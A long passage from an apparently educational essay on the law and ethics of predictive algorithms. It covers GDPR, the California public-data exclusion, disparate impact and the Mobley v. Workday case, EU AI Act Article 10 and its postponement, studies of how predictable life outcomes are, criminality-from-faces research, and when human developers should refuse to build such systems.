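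Poland's data protection authority tested that exception in 2019, when it fined a company about €220,000 for reusing details from public business registers. The company had data on some six million people but had notified only the 90,000 or so whose email addresses it held, because it thought posting letters to the rest would cost too much. More than 12,000 of those notified objected to the use of their data, which suggests that notice is more than a formality. A Warsaw court later upheld the duty to inform people who were still in business, but told the authority to reconsider the fine.

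The GDPR gives researchers more freedom to reuse data. It treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, provided the researchers take precautions such as replacing names with codes. Its preamble interprets research broadly, including privately funded work and technological development. But it also specifies that statistical results are not used to make decisions about particular people. A developer who studies why borrowers default could therefore rely on these provisions more easily than a city that uses a score from that study to refuse someone a loan.

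### The American exclusion for public information

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the Common Rule covers only some research. Many states have passed their own privacy laws. California's gives people the right to find out what personal information a business has about them and to have some of it deleted, but its definition of personal information excludes "publicly available" information. This includes government records and information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made available to the general public by the person or by widely distributed media. Virginia and other states have similar exclusions.

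The law does not cover an excluded record, so the person it describes cannot use the law to have it deleted. But in California, biometric information, such as a template of someone's face, does not count as public if a business collected it without the person's knowledge. This could affect developers who use CommonPool because, as Hong and colleagues observe, the table that marks faces for blurring also helps anyone who wants to extract them.

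Legislators excluded publicly available information because American courts strongly protect people who repeat such information after obtaining it lawfully, and a law that let people delete themselves from court records could obstruct journalists. But the exclusion suits a journalist checking one court record much better than a company copying billions of pages. Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to rethink what "publicly available" means so that it limits indiscriminate scraping. They distinguish the data subject from the uploader, who may have posted a picture without the subject's knowledge. For example, the child in the hospital bed did not publish the photograph. A company that has never looked at its images can hardly form a reasonable belief about who posted each one.

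Hong and colleagues also argue that regulating a widely used dataset may work better than regulating every model trained on it. One correction to a dataset could protect people in thousands of later projects. However, this approach would mainly affect published datasets unless regulators could also inspect the ones companies keep secret.

### Intent and effect in discrimination law

Privacy law mostly protects data subjects, so model subjects have to rely more on discrimination law. In the United States, discrimination law recognises two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex, and requires proof of intent. Disparate impact concerns practices that look neutral but burden a protected group more than others, even if no one intended it.

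The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they had anything to do with doing the jobs well. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main law against employment discrimination, in 1991. A case has three steps:

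1. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by proposing an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose a company's program selects 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 180 of 1,000 Black applicants, partly because it favours people who live near the office. The company replies that employees with long commutes tend to quit. An applicant's expert then shows that a version that ignores distance would select 270 of the Black applicants and predict resignations equally well. If the company refuses to use that version, the applicant should win, even though nobody at the company meant to discriminate.

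The second step can be too easy for the developer of a predictive algorithm to satisfy. Barocas and Selbst pointed out in 2016 that such an algorithm is designed to find whatever predicts the label, so an employer can easily show that its scores predict that label. If the label is a prejudiced manager's ratings, a court that looks only at predictive accuracy could accept the prejudice as a business necessity. The label itself should be open to challenge at this step. The step is even easier in age discrimination cases, where the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

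Liability for disparate impact does not depend on intent, so a developer cannot defend against a claim by saying that the bias was already in the records. However, disparate impact laws mostly bind employers, lenders and landlords, and a developer may not work for any of them.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday is a California company that sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023, alleging that its algorithms had helped reject him for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for. He did not sue the employers. Workday replied that it was a software provider and that its customers did the hiring.

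In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case against Workday to go ahead on the theory that the company was the employers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that an agent can be liable in its own right if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, Lin stressed the allegation that Workday's software did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. On that reasoning, a company that makes spreadsheet software would be unlikely to be liable when a recruiter uses it to sort applicants.

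Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* gives her reasons. Some rejections arrived within an hour of an application and outside business hours, which suggested that no human had read it. The timing, the number of rejections and the allegation that Workday had used biased training data made it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would amount to discrimination if true, so the ruling does not establish that the software was biased.

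Three more plaintiffs later joined with claims under California employment law. Workday objected that the applicants and jobs were often in other states. On 22 June 2026 Lin let these claims proceed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs, runs and controls the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday's liability under this law does not depend on its customers' liability, because an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. Since many software companies are based in California, the ruling could affect applicants almost anywhere.

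The same order allowed a claim about proxies for disability, such as medical leave or work history patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. A developer who receives old personnel files may see a gap in employment as an ordinary feature. Workday denies all the claims. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company said that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups.

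The plaintiffs will not see the data from those tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that another judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data, because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Privilege may encourage companies to test candidly, without fear that a bad result will be used in court. It also lets a company cite its testing in public while withholding the evidence, which is poor accountability.

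Other rulings have widened the case. HR Dive reported that Lin held in March 2026 that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims under that law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reports that the plaintiffs sought to turn the case into a class action in September.

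Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that two companies built the three features at issue, that each employer configures them differently, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of those who joined. It also argues that plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

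The last argument is weaker than it sounds because most job applications fail, so a list of rejections from both kinds of employer reveals little. A better test would be whether older applicants do worse relative to younger ones where the features are on. But Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include age, and that their expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Without age data, the first step of a disparate impact case becomes very difficult.

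Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software disadvantaged anyone or whether Workday acted as an agent. Other trial courts need not follow Lin's rulings. Workday is the only defendant, so the case will not decide what legal duties an individual engineer has.

The EU's highest court considered a similar defence in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the lending decisions. The GDPR restricts decisions made entirely by computer if they significantly affect someone, and the court held that producing the score was itself such a decision when the bank relied heavily on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, perhaps neither company would have had to explain a refusal, because the bank would not have known how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision.

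### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, but the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also requires preventive work on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits and policing. The main duties fall on the "provider", the company or public body that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A European city could therefore be the provider of its loan software even if a contractor wrote it.

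Article 10 deals with the data used for training and testing. It fits the problems of existing data unusually well:

| What the provider must examine | What this would mean for the loan program |
|---|---|
| The origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection | Past applicants gave the information to get a loan |
| How people labelled, cleaned and combined the data | A records officer merged the files of two offices |
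| Assumptions about what the data measure | One office recorded a default after 30 days and the other after 90 |
| Possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs | A refused applicant can never create a record of repayment |
| Gaps that could prevent compliance | The files contain no outcomes for people the fund turned down |

The provider must also take suitable steps to prevent and reduce the biases it finds. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 10 does not set a measure of fairness or a limit on disparities. This leaves providers room for judgement, but one could carry out every examination and still release an unfair program. Researchers who train a model only for a scientific study have none of these duties, because the Act exempts systems built and used solely for research, as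 Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

These duties should have begun for most high-risk systems in August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. It gives late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The dates are now as follows:

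| Kind of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| A stand-alone system, such as one for hiring or credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| A system already on the market by the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly |
| An existing system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

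Under the third rule, a vendor that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 10. Redesigning the tool would trigger the full duties, so the vendor has a reason to leave a flawed design alone. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the extra time does not materially reduce the work companies will have to do, and that separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation.

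The Omnibus also helps developers look for bias sooner. European law generally forbids organisations to process data about ethnicity, health and other sensitive traits, so a developer could have a duty to avoid discrimination but no clear permission to test for it. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to those that make or use other AI systems and models. Article 4a is already in effect, although the duty to examine data for bias does not yet apply.

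An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must secure the data, limit who can see them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for tight limits of this kind in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

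Another condition forbids giving other parties access to the data. This protects people from leaks, but it could also prevent an independent auditor from directly checking the results for each ethnic group. Auditors might have to write tests for the organisation's staff to run, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits testing but does not require it, so an organisation that prefers not to know about a disparity can choose not to test.

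### Federal policy and Colorado's law

American federal policy has moved away from disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump signed an order on 23 April 2025 directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights cases. The commission had backed Mobley in opposing Workday's motion to dismiss, citing its own guidance on hiring algorithms, which it later deleted. The federal consumer finance regulator's 2026 lending rule also moves away from disparate impact.

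An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so disparate impact remains part of Title VII and applicants can still sue, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley* are doing. But a private plaintiff must first suspect that an algorithm was involved, then find a lawyer and pay experts. Claims Journal reports that experts attribute the small number of such lawsuits partly to applicants not knowing when employers use AI. A government agency can investigate without waiting for an applicant to find out.

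States can also impose their own duties. The law Colorado passed in 2024 came closest to the European approach. It required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, and to tell customers what kinds of data they had trained on and how they had checked the sources for bias. Businesses complained that the law was costly and that "reasonable care" was vague. Legislators could not agree on a rewrite, so in August 2025 they postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. The contents remained in dispute after the delay, so a developer should check the current text rather than rely on summaries of the 2024 version.

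### Arguments for and against these rules

Opponents of disparate impact believe that the law should forbid unequal treatment but not unequal results. They argue that an employer who fears a lawsuit over statistics may start treating individuals according to race to make the numbers match. This is a real danger when a court or regulator looks only at ratios. Under the full test, however, an employer can keep a practice that produces a disparity if the job requires it and no equally good alternative exists.

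Requiring proof of intent instead would exempt most biased algorithms. Nobody has shown, for example, that the developers of the hospital algorithm meant to disadvantage Black patients. Lin also dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. If intent were the only test, a company would have little legal reason to check what its old records contain.

Critics of the AI Act and similar rules object more to the burden of compliance. The Omnibus itself acknowledges that this burden was proving heavier than legislators had expected. Large vendors can spread the cost of documenting a dataset over thousands of customers, but a small company with one product cannot. A competent developer of a program that decides who gets a job or a loan would ask most of the questions in Article 10 anyway, so the extra cost should come from recording the answers and proving them to others. The delay is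 harder to defend for systems already in use, although without agreed standards a provider could not be sure what would satisfy a regulator.

The law also has to decide which companies to hold responsible. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that no single company in an AI supply chain has all the relevant information. A model's developer doesn't know how customers will use it, and the customers don't know its weaknesses. Placing every duty on one company would therefore make it liable for things it could not know or control. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would keep the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI, while giving developers and intermediaries duties that match their contribution, knowledge and power to prevent harm. Ana and Ben, the two developers who inherited the same bad label, differ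 in these three respects.

### What the law leaves to ethics

Most legal duties fall on organisations. Under the GDPR or the AI Act, a regulator would normally pursue the city rather than Ana, even though she was the person who could have compared the payment dates. This is mostly sensible, because the city has the money and authority to put things right. It also means a developer can do careless work without breaking any law that applies to her personally.

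Discrimination law also protects only certain groups. Northgate's applicants suffered because clerks there recorded defaults sooner than clerks in Riverside did. Living in Northgate is not a protected trait. If the two districts have the same mix of races, sexes and ages, a refused applicant may therefore have no discrimination claim, even though the refusal is just as undeserved. People whom an algorithm underrates because they are poor or pay in cash are often in the same position.

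A lawful use of data can still wrong the people the data describes. Under California's exclusion for publicly available information, a company might be free to collect résumés that job seekers had posted on open websites and use them to train a program that guesses who has a criminal record. Few of the job seekers would expect a company to use their résumés to keep other people out of work. A developer asked to build that program could not decide whether to do so just by checking that the résumés were legally public.

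## When should a predictive algorithm not be built?

A fairness test cannot settle whether an algorithm should be built. A program that guesses from a résumé who has a criminal record might make errors at the same rate for every racial group and still be something nobody should build. Critics of fairness research complain that researchers usually accept the task and ask only how to do it fairly.

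Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace this habit to abstraction, the programmer's practice of leaving out whatever a piece of software does not need. They describe five "abstraction traps":

- Framing: judging fairness without considering everyone who affects the outcome.
- Portability: moving a tool into a setting it does not suit.
- Formalism: reducing fairness to a formula.
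- Ripple effect: overlooking how a tool changes the people and institutions around it.
- Solutionism: assuming that the best solution must be technical.

Bail scores illustrate the framing trap. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow those recommendations but also detain 5 of the remaining 80 defendants in one group and 20 of the remaining 80 in the other group. The actual detention rates are then 25% and 40%, but a developer who tests only the tool would see a recommended detention rate of 20% for both groups.

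Solutionism, the assumption that a problem calls for a technical solution, bears most directly on whether to build an algorithm. A developer who starts with a model can keep improving it and accounting for more of its context without asking whether there should be a model. Selbst and colleagues advise studying the likely effects first, and resisting new technology where a situation is too complex to model. The advice is sensible but hard to apply, because nearly every institution is complex.

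### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues more specifically against predictive optimization, which it defines as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS and the city's loan program fit this definition. PredPol does not, because it chose places to patrol, and neither does a program that imitates past admissions officers, because it copies judgements instead of predicting an outcome.

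Wang and colleagues raise seven objections:

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student likely to drop out may be moving to another city, so tutoring would not help |
| The label differs from what matters | Courts want to know about future crimes, but the records show arrests |
| The training data do not match the people scored | In some places that use one American bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
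| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which could use 137 |
| Technical changes cannot remove the causes of unequal results | Outreach to high schools may do more for college admissions than adjusting an algorithm |
| Letting people contest decisions reduces the savings | Defendants could not correct errors in the criminal histories that COMPAS used |
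| People respond to the algorithm | A proposed score for kidney transplants would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys |

"Against Predictive Optimization" tests these seven objections on eight systems with serious consequences, chosen from 47 possible examples found in a search of 387 reports, articles and web pages. The eight include COMPAS, Upstart's lending model, the hospital algorithm that predicted cost, and a tool for deciding which families to investigate for child maltreatment. The paper found at least some evidence for each objection in every one of the eight systems.

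The evidence is uneven. For Velogica, which scores applicants for life insurance, all seven findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. Wang and colleagues drew their objections from past controversies, some of them about these same systems, so it isn't surprising that the objections fit. The objection about unequal results is right about their causes, but technical work can still reduce a disparity, as the search for fairer versions of Upstart's model showed.

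In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", which means that developers should have to justify it before critics have to prove harm. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they argue instead that it fails "on its own terms", because it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. They don't condemn every use in either version. A court that uses predictions to detain people needs far more justification than a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on developers when the stakes are high, because they have the data and outsiders usually don't. But the eight cases do not show that the algorithms did worse than whatever they replaced.

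### How predictable are people's lives?

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how accurately algorithms could predict life outcomes under unusually good conditions. Social scientists had followed thousands of American children born around 2000 through repeated interviews and home visits. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used these existing data to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, mostly from birth to age nine. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest.

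The organisers scored the predictions by comparing them with a guess that ignores everything about a family:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists best scores of 0.23 for predicting material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a parent's layoff, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A score of 0.19 means the squared error is 81% of what guessing the average would produce, so the typical error, its square root, is 90% as large. Even with thousands of variables, the best of 160 teams made the typical error only 10% smaller. A model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

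To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. Many had children whose grades the best model had predicted badly. One girl's father died after the age-nine survey, and she later dropped out of school. A boy did badly in the one term that counted because he was attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

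Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. Irreducible error comes from differences between people whose records are identical, and learning error comes from misjudging the average for those people. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files and 30 of them would default. The best possible prediction for each is 30%, which leaves an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A program that predicts 50% adds a learning error of 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.25. A better algorithm can remove only the learning error. Recording more facts could separate the applicants who would default from those who would not, but fewer people would then share each combination of facts, so learning accurately would take many more cases.

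Newer work has mostly confirmed the result. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, about 0.01 higher than that of a model with a single variable. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and did not test the newest kinds of model.

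*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Dutch project in which 147 researchers tried to predict which adults would have a child within three years. Some worked with government records on millions of people. The best model for those records identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. A language model and another recent type of neural network did slightly worse than older methods based on decision trees. A much smaller survey produced better predictions for the same people, largely because it included a question about whether they planned to have children. Even very large administrative datasets may lack the most useful information.

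The best evidence that newer models can do better comes from *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. The model correctly predicted the next recorded event in a person's life 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It improved timing substantially, getting both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. But some events nearly determine the next one, as when the start of military service leads to its end, so we can infer little from these scores about whether such a model could predict who will default.

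The Fragile Families Challenge tested predictions six years ahead, but many institutions predict only weeks or months ahead, so its results don't justify rejecting every predictive algorithm. Weak predictions can also be useful. Suppose 20% of the city's loan applicants default, but 40% of those in the tenth rated riskiest do. If the city refused everyone in that tenth, 60% of the refusals would be mistakes. If it offered them debt advice instead, each mistake would take only an hour of somebody's time.

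### Criminality and character from faces

Some predictive algorithms should not be built because they rest on a faulty premise, such as the idea that a person's face reveals criminality. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang posted *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, a study of 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men, 730 of them convicts or wanted suspects. Their best program distinguished the two groups with about 90% accuracy. The photographs of convicts and suspects came from the police, and the rest came from the web. Critics noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples wore white collars and seemed to be smiling slightly, so the program may have relied on clothes and expressions to separate the groups.

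Even if the 90% accuracy were real, the program would be useless for finding criminals. If 50 of 10,000 people are criminals, a program that correctly classifies 90% of criminals and 90% of everyone else flags 45 criminals and 995 other people, so only about 4% of the people it flags are criminals.

Two more attempts failed in 2020. The *Journal of Big Data* retracted a study by Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall that compared police mugshots with pictures from other face datasets and reported 97% accuracy. Hashemi and Hall had not sought ethics approval for using the photographs. Harrisburg University announced software that it said could predict criminality from a face with 80% accuracy and "no racial bias", but withdrew the announcement within days, after criticism online. More than 2,000 researchers and others later signed a letter against publishing the research, and the publisher, Springer,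 said it had rejected the paper.

Predicting criminality from faces would be unsound even with better photographs, because the label is a conviction, which depends on what police, prosecutors and judges did as well as on what the person did. If people with certain facial features are more likely to be suspected, a program could predict convictions from faces by detecting only the effects of that prejudice. The EU's AI Act now bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

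Research on faces and character has continued in a more respectable form. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue estimated five personality traits from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 business school graduates. The estimates helped predict a person's school rank, pay and career progress. They added about as much information as grades and test scores, and were only modestly correlated with them. The economists wrote that the measure could be suitable for wide use in research and hiring, but warned that using it to screen job applicants raises ethical concerns about statistical discrimination and personal autonomy.

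That warning deserves more weight than the suggestion about hiring. The method builds on earlier software, developed by comparing volunteers' selfies with their answers to a personality questionnaire. Given two people, that software correctly picked the one who scored higher on a trait about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A link between such estimates and pay does not show that the trait caused the higher pay. Employers also react to faces, and if they pay people more for looking confident, a hiring program trained on careers would repeat that preference and present it as a measure of personality, and a rejected applicant could do little about it. The graduates also posted their photographs to present themselves to employers and colleagues, which did not amount to agreeing to a personality test.

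### What if the alternative is worse?

Refusing to build an algorithm leaves the decision to people, who get tired, hold prejudices and often can't explain their choices. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, had biases of their own. Anyone with access to a program can test it in minutes by rerunning a thousand old cases with only the defendant's race changed, which nobody can ask a judge to do. An institution can also correct a program everywhere at once, while retraining hundreds of officials is slow and may not work.

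Some of the best evidence for this view comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a bail study by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and others. They trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City to predict which defendants would miss a court date. According to a summary by Lundberg and colleagues, replacing judges with the algorithm could reduce the number of people in jail before trial by 40%, with no increase in crime and smaller racial disparities. Tens of thousands of people could keep a job or a home as a result.

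The researchers had to deal with selective labels, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have appeared in court. They relied on some judges being more lenient than others and on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers take the 90, whose behaviour they can observe, and have the algorithm pick 10 of them to detain. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 miss court, it chose better than the strict judges.

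This method is convincing for the range in which judges differ. The 40% figure goes beyond that range, because it uses the behaviour of released defendants to estimate how jailed defendants with similar records would have behaved. The estimate would be misleading if judges had jailed people for good reasons that aren't in the files. The study also assumes that courts would follow the algorithm. It measures success by missed hearings and crime, although a judge may reasonably care about other things, such as a defendant's children.

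Studies of algorithms in use have been less encouraging. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received a risk score in randomly chosen cases. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the score did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and that following it automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that following only the tool that scores reports of child maltreatment would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families were investigated. Social workers who could overrule the tool reduced the gap to 9 points.

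The New York algorithm was a complex model of local cases, while the Wisconsin score was a simple points system developed elsewhere, so the results can all be correct. They make it hard to claim that either people or algorithms generally decide better. An institution has to compare people and algorithms on its own cases, including what its staff do with a score.

### A test for refusal

A developer who is deciding whether to take on a project can ask four questions:

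| Question | Refusing loans | Offering debt advice | Finding criminals from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the label record what matters? | Yes, once both offices define default in the same way | Partly: it shows who struggled, not who would benefit from advice | No |
| Is it better than the present process? | Unknown until the city tests it | Unknown, but mistakes cost little | There is no credible evidence that it is |
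| Can people contest the result? | Yes, if they can see and correct the facts used | They can decline the advice | Hardly, since nobody can correct a face |
| Could the same records guide help instead of suspicion? | Yes | They already do | No |

The question about the label comes first because good answers to the other questions can't make up for a meaningless label. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) similarly proposes questions about validity for teams to discuss when deciding whether a predictive task is legitimate. If the label is wrong and nobody can repair or replace it, the developer should refuse to build the algorithm. Ana could have corrected the city's definition of default, so she had a reason to delay the program but not to abandon it.

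The comparison should include a simple rule as well as the present staff, because complex models often add little. If refusing anyone with two missed payments catches 55 of 100 defaulters and a program catches 57 with as many wrongful refusals, the city should probably use the rule, which applicants can understand. It could also lend by lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Wang and colleagues recommend partial lotteries where nobody can predict success well. Lotteries also help developers, because the winners' repayment records would not reflect a loan officer's choices.

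Public categories are another alternative. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities put groups such as health workers and older people first. People could understand the categories, argue about them and see when their turn would come. Categories are cruder than scores, though, and well-organised groups can lobby for priority.

People can contest a decision only if they know which facts counted against them and someone has the authority to change the result. Wang and colleagues found that none of the eight systems they examined seemed to offer this adequately. The comparison should also include the staff time spent on appeals. If the city refuses 300 applicants, a third of them appeal and each appeal takes an hour, those 100 hours must be subtracted from the time the program saves. When a decision can take away someone's freedom, income or children, a developer should refuse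 to build a system that allows no meaningful appeal.

Using predictions to help people rather than punish them can change the ethics of a project, even when the data stay the same. A court could use a list of people likely to miss a hearing to jail them or to send them reminders, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminders reduced missed hearings. High scores from the Allegheny tool do not distinguish poverty from abuse, but a poor family might welcome money or childcare and dread an investigation. Help can also be intrusive, and predicting who is in trouble does not identify who would benefit, so the institution still has to test whether the help works.

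Some institutions may not need a prediction. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the computer scientist Hilde Weerts discusses Amnesty International's view that the Dutch government has handled fraud detection so badly that it might be better to stop using algorithms for it. Weerts partly agrees but thinks careful work could succeed in some cases. She adds that such work is so expensive that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud.

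### Does refusing matter if someone else will build it?

Developers often suspect that refusing to build a harmful program would achieve nothing, because the employer would give the work to somebody less careful. Suppose a careful developer's program would cause a fraction *m* of the harm that a careless developer's would, and the chance that a careless developer takes over is *q*. If the harm from the careless program counts as 1, building the program carefully causes *m*, and refusing causes *q* on average. If care would halve the harm and a careless replacement is 80% likely, building the program does less harm, 0.5 compared with 0.8. If a careless replacement is only 30% likely, refusing does less.

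This calculation gives a careful developer a real reason to stay on the loan program, where better labels and an appeals process would protect applicants. It gives almost no reason to build a detector of criminal faces, because care can't reduce the harm much when the premise is false. In that case *m* is close to 1, so refusing is at least as good as building unless a replacement is nearly certain. Even then, many people would think it wrong to do the work personally, just as they would refuse a bribe even if a colleague would take it instead.

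Refusal can also make a replacement less likely, especially when the refusal is public or shared. Harrisburg University withdrew its announcement after public criticism. Wang and colleagues report that Oregon dropped a child welfare tool after criticism of the similar one in Allegheny County. A private resignation may have no such effect, and some employees can't afford to resign. But the professional codes support raising the alarm, and a developer who stays can give the managers written answers to the four questions. Whoever takes over the project would have to address those answers, and the managers could not later claim they hadn't been told.
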